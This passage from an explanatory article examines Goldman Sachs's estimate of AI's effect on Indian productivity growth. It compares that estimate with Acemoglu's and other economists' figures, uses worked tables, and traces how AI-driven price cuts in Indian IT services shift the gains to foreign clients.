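- Workers who keep their jobs use some of the time AI frees to produce more.
- Displaced workers eventually find other jobs and produce something there.

The economists base the second effect on five studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI. After adoption, annual growth in output per worker at those firms rose by a median of 2.6 percentage points. Early adopters are often well-run firms that might have sped up anyway, so the figure could be too high for an average employer.

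Goldman Sachs assumes that most displaced workers find jobs that are only slightly less productive, so displacement increases growth in its estimates. In the baseline, where AI displaces 7% of workers, AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to US growth. That falls to 1.2 points if AI displaces nobody and rises to 2.4 if it displaces many more workers.

A made-up economy shows how much depends on the third effect. It has 100 workers who each produce 100 units, for a total of 10,000. AI takes over ten workers' jobs entirely, at no cost, and helps another 45 workers produce 5% more, which adds 225 units.

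| What the ten displaced workers do | Total output | Change in output | Output per person at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find jobs producing 90 units each | 11,125 | +11.3% | 111.3 |
| Find jobs producing 50 units each | 10,725 | +7.3% | 107.3 |
| Stay idle | 10,225 | +2.3% | 113.6 |

The economy gains least when the ten displaced workers stay idle, but labour productivity is highest in that case because it excludes people who aren't working. Faster productivity growth therefore doesn't show that displaced workers are doing well. The middle row may be the most realistic for India, where casual labourers earn about half as much as salaried workers.

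The bank's jobs estimate and productivity estimate are hard to reconcile if displaced workers find jobs nearly as productive as their old ones. If AI did all the work in the at-risk jobs, which are 5–7% of all Indian jobs, and the displaced workers produced 90% as much elsewhere, this alone would raise India's output by 4–6%. The bank's baseline gain is only 4%, and it has to include gains from the quarter of Indian workers whom AI would complement. Sengupta's team must therefore expect many at-risk jobs to survive the decade, displaced workers to produce much less in their new jobs, or the cost of AI to offset much of the savings.

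### Why is the estimate lower than in 2023?

The bank's 2023 analysis put India's gain at about 0.7 points a year, according to Business Standard. Most of the fall to 0.4 seems to come from a lower estimate of how much of India's work AI could do.

Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could do 25% of US work and would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.06 points for each 1% of work. At that rate, the 11–12% of Indian work it then considered exposed gives 0.7 points, which matches its published figure. The 2026 baseline of 13–15% of non-farm tasks is only 7–9% of all Indian work, which gives 0.4–0.5 points at the same rate. So the bank may be no more pessimistic than before about how much AI raises output where it can be used.

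The new range for India also looks like a scaled-down version of the US one. Hatzius and colleagues estimated a US gain of 0.3 points, a fifth of the US baseline, if AI never gets beyond difficulty level 2, and 2.9 points, about twice the baseline, if it reaches level 6. India's range runs from 0.1 points, a quarter of its baseline, to 0.8 points, twice its baseline.

The 2023 paper doesn't explain why the gain should double at the top of the range when stronger AI raises the exposed share of US work only from 25% to 27%. Perhaps the economists assumed that more capable AI also saves more time on tasks that weaker AI could already do. That would be reasonable, but the 0.8 figure would then depend on an assumption that outsiders can't check.

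### Why does the bank expect GDP to gain less?

In later global work, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani kept the estimate of 1.5 points a year for US productivity but forecast that AI would add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034. They expected 0.3 points in other developed markets, 0.2 in advanced emerging markets, and less in other emerging markets. The US figure of 0.4 is not comparable with India's 0.4, which is for productivity rather than GDP.

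Briggs and Kodnani give two main reasons for the gap. Their ordinary forecasts already include technological progress, much of it from computers and software, so adding all of AI's effect would count some of that progress twice. Productivity growth also tends to slow as countries develop, and part of AI's contribution may only offset that slowdown. Slow adoption outside the United States lowers the 2034 figures further.

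The press accounts give no GDP estimate for India. If India's GDP gained about a quarter as much as its productivity, as in the US forecast, AI would add roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth. This estimate is crude because the two countries will adopt AI at different speeds.

Orlik is more optimistic, telling Business Standard that AI could add as much as 0.9 percentage points a year to India's GDP growth if it mainly helps people do their jobs. Because this is an upper limit, it is fairer to compare it with the top of Goldman Sachs's productivity range, 0.8 points. Orlik expects the gains to appear in three to five years because companies first have to build AI into their systems and procedures.

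### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI than Goldman Sachs does. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

*productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks*

Making a task cheaper raises productivity in proportion to the task's value. If tasks worth 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by 2%. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital together.

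In a 2024 draft, Acemoglu assumed that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of US tasks within ten years and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out that this is the total for the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to under 0.55% because many remaining tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success from which AI can learn.

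The formula needs the share of India's output that is exposed to AI, which the press accounts don't give. About 14% of non-farm tasks are exposed and 57% of workers are outside farming, so the share is about 8% when counted by workers. The share of output is probably higher, because office workers produce more than average. Finance, IT and professional services make up about 23% of India's gross value added, a measure close to GDP, according to Equirus Economics in IANS's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026). If AI could do half the work in those industries and 5% elsewhere, the exposed share would be about 15% of output.

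The first two rows below use Acemoglu's assumptions that companies can profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years and save about 15% on them. The third uses more optimistic assumptions.

| Exposed share of output | Share of exposed tasks automated | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 23% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 23% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 50% | 27% | 2.0% |

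Output per worker should rise by more than TFP, because more efficient companies tend to invest in more equipment. If labour receives half of national income, a standard growth model makes the rise in output per worker roughly double the rise in TFP. The three rows then give gains in output per worker of about 0.6%, 1% and 4%. Acemoglu's assumptions therefore put India at or below the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range. To reach the bank's baseline, companies would have to automate about twice as much of the exposed work and save nearly twice as much on each task.

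The assumption that 23% of the exposed work will be automated is the one most likely to be out of date, because Acemoglu chose it before today's AI agents existed. A higher share would raise the gain in direct proportion.

#### Replies to Acemoglu

Acemoglu's figure is a gain of 0.71% over the decade. The economist writing on Marginal Revolution instead considered a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure if it means 0.71 points a year.

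Merali (2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) kept Acemoglu's framework but used new experimental data and allowed for AI to keep improving. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Extending this trend, Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

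That is probably more than the experiment can support. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and were more self-contained than most office work, as are the tasks METR uses to test AI models. AI raised participants' earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed several steps with other software. Participants used chatbots with few tools, so the $0.34 figure understates what current agents can do. Merali also assumes that running AI stays cheap.

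Other economists think even large improvements in AI may have a limited effect on growth. In a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, tasks are poor replacements for one another, so the tasks people still perform limit growth across the whole economy. The review also cites a model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

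### Do gains at the desk reach output?

Faster work doesn't always produce more output. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings and court dates. An Indian insurer could have the same problem. If AI lets its clerks check claims in half the time, but its surveyors can still inspect only two damaged cars a day, it won't settle more claims. It would gain only by employing fewer clerks or giving them other useful work.

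*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites studies of individual tasks that found large productivity gains in writing, consulting and customer support. But people can become less productive when they use AI for work it does badly. The paper also cites evidence that investment in AI helps companies grow, mainly by developing new products, but that larger companies get most of the benefit. This matters in India, where so many people work for themselves or in tiny businesses.

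There is little evidence from India on how generative AI affects national output. *India's invisible AI boom* (Sahdev, 2026) describes offices, call centres and government departments where people finish drafts sooner and catch errors earlier, but finds no clear sign of this in GDP or productivity statistics. The column is one observer's account and doesn't measure how much faster the work has become. Even a real gain of 0.4 points would be hard to see in those statistics, because it is small compared with the effect of a bad monsoon or a jump in oil prices.

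Any productivity gains should appear early in the IT industry. TCS, HCLTech and others report sharp growth in revenue from AI work while total revenue grows only modestly, according to Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026). Some of the AI work may be replacing older services the same clients used to buy, so AI revenue is a poor measure of extra output.

### Which industries gain most?

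Goldman Sachs expects the largest productivity gains in media and entertainment, education and healthcare, and smaller ones in construction, textiles and manufacturing.

Gains in education and healthcare may barely show up in official figures. Statisticians usually value free public services by what they cost to provide, because they have no market price. If AI helps a government teacher give better lessons to the same class for the same salary, the children learn more but measured output doesn't change. By contrast, a media studio that makes twice as many videos may record higher output even if total viewing doesn't rise.

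### Who gets the gains?

The press accounts don't divide the 0.4 points between wages, profits and lower prices. The best evidence on who benefits comes from IT services, where clients are taking a large share of the gains.

The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized IT company, told Reuters that its clients want the same work for 25–30% less (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*). HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026) reports that many IT clients now reopen contracts within two years of signing rather than waiting for them to expire, especially contracts worth more than $50 million a year.

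Some contracts set out how to share the savings. Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed to split theirs, according to people familiar with the terms. HCLTech will receive nothing from the German utility E.ON in the first year of a cloud contract, and its later payments depend partly on efficiency gains.

Suppose an Indian company charges a foreign client $4 million a year for the work of 100 people. AI then lets 75 people do the same work, and the client demands a 25% discount, which cuts the company's revenue to $3 million. Revenue per employee is still $40,000, although each person does a third more work. The client gets the entire saving, and 25 people need other work. India's measured productivity rises if statisticians adjust correctly for the lower price, but its income from the contract falls by a quarter.

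Brokers' estimates of the price cuts are much smaller than 25%, because only some contracts come up for renegotiation each year. The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range bound at 3 per cent* reports a base case of 3.5% from one brokerage. Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce revenue by 3–4% this financial year, though the pressure may ease over the next two or three quarters, according to WebIndia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). If the whole industry's $315 billion of revenue fell by 3–4%, clients would save $9–13 billion a year, and most of those savings would go abroad.

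The IT companies have so far protected their profit margins. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that TCS kept its operating margin at 24% in the September quarter and Infosys kept its at 21%. This suggests that AI is lowering costs about as fast as clients are lowering prices. That may not last, because clients are still demanding "pass-back of the productivity gains", as BNP Paribas notes in ProKerala's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Tech Mahindra's chief executive has complained that some rivals guarantee prices on the assumption that productivity will rise by 70–80% within five to seven years. If it rises more slowly, those rivals will have to absorb the difference.

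Smaller companies can also gain at the expense of larger ones. In April–June, revenue grew by 16% at Persistent and by a third at its rival Coforge, compared with 1–3% at the four largest firms. AI has made a huge workforce less of an advantage when bidding for contracts.

Orlik expects workers' incomes to rise with productivity if AI makes people better at their existing jobs. If AI replaces them, he expects business owners and early investors to take most of the gains. Indian households may not gain much from lower prices. Equirus points out that food, commodities and physical services dominate India's consumer price index, and AI has so far done little to make them cheaper.
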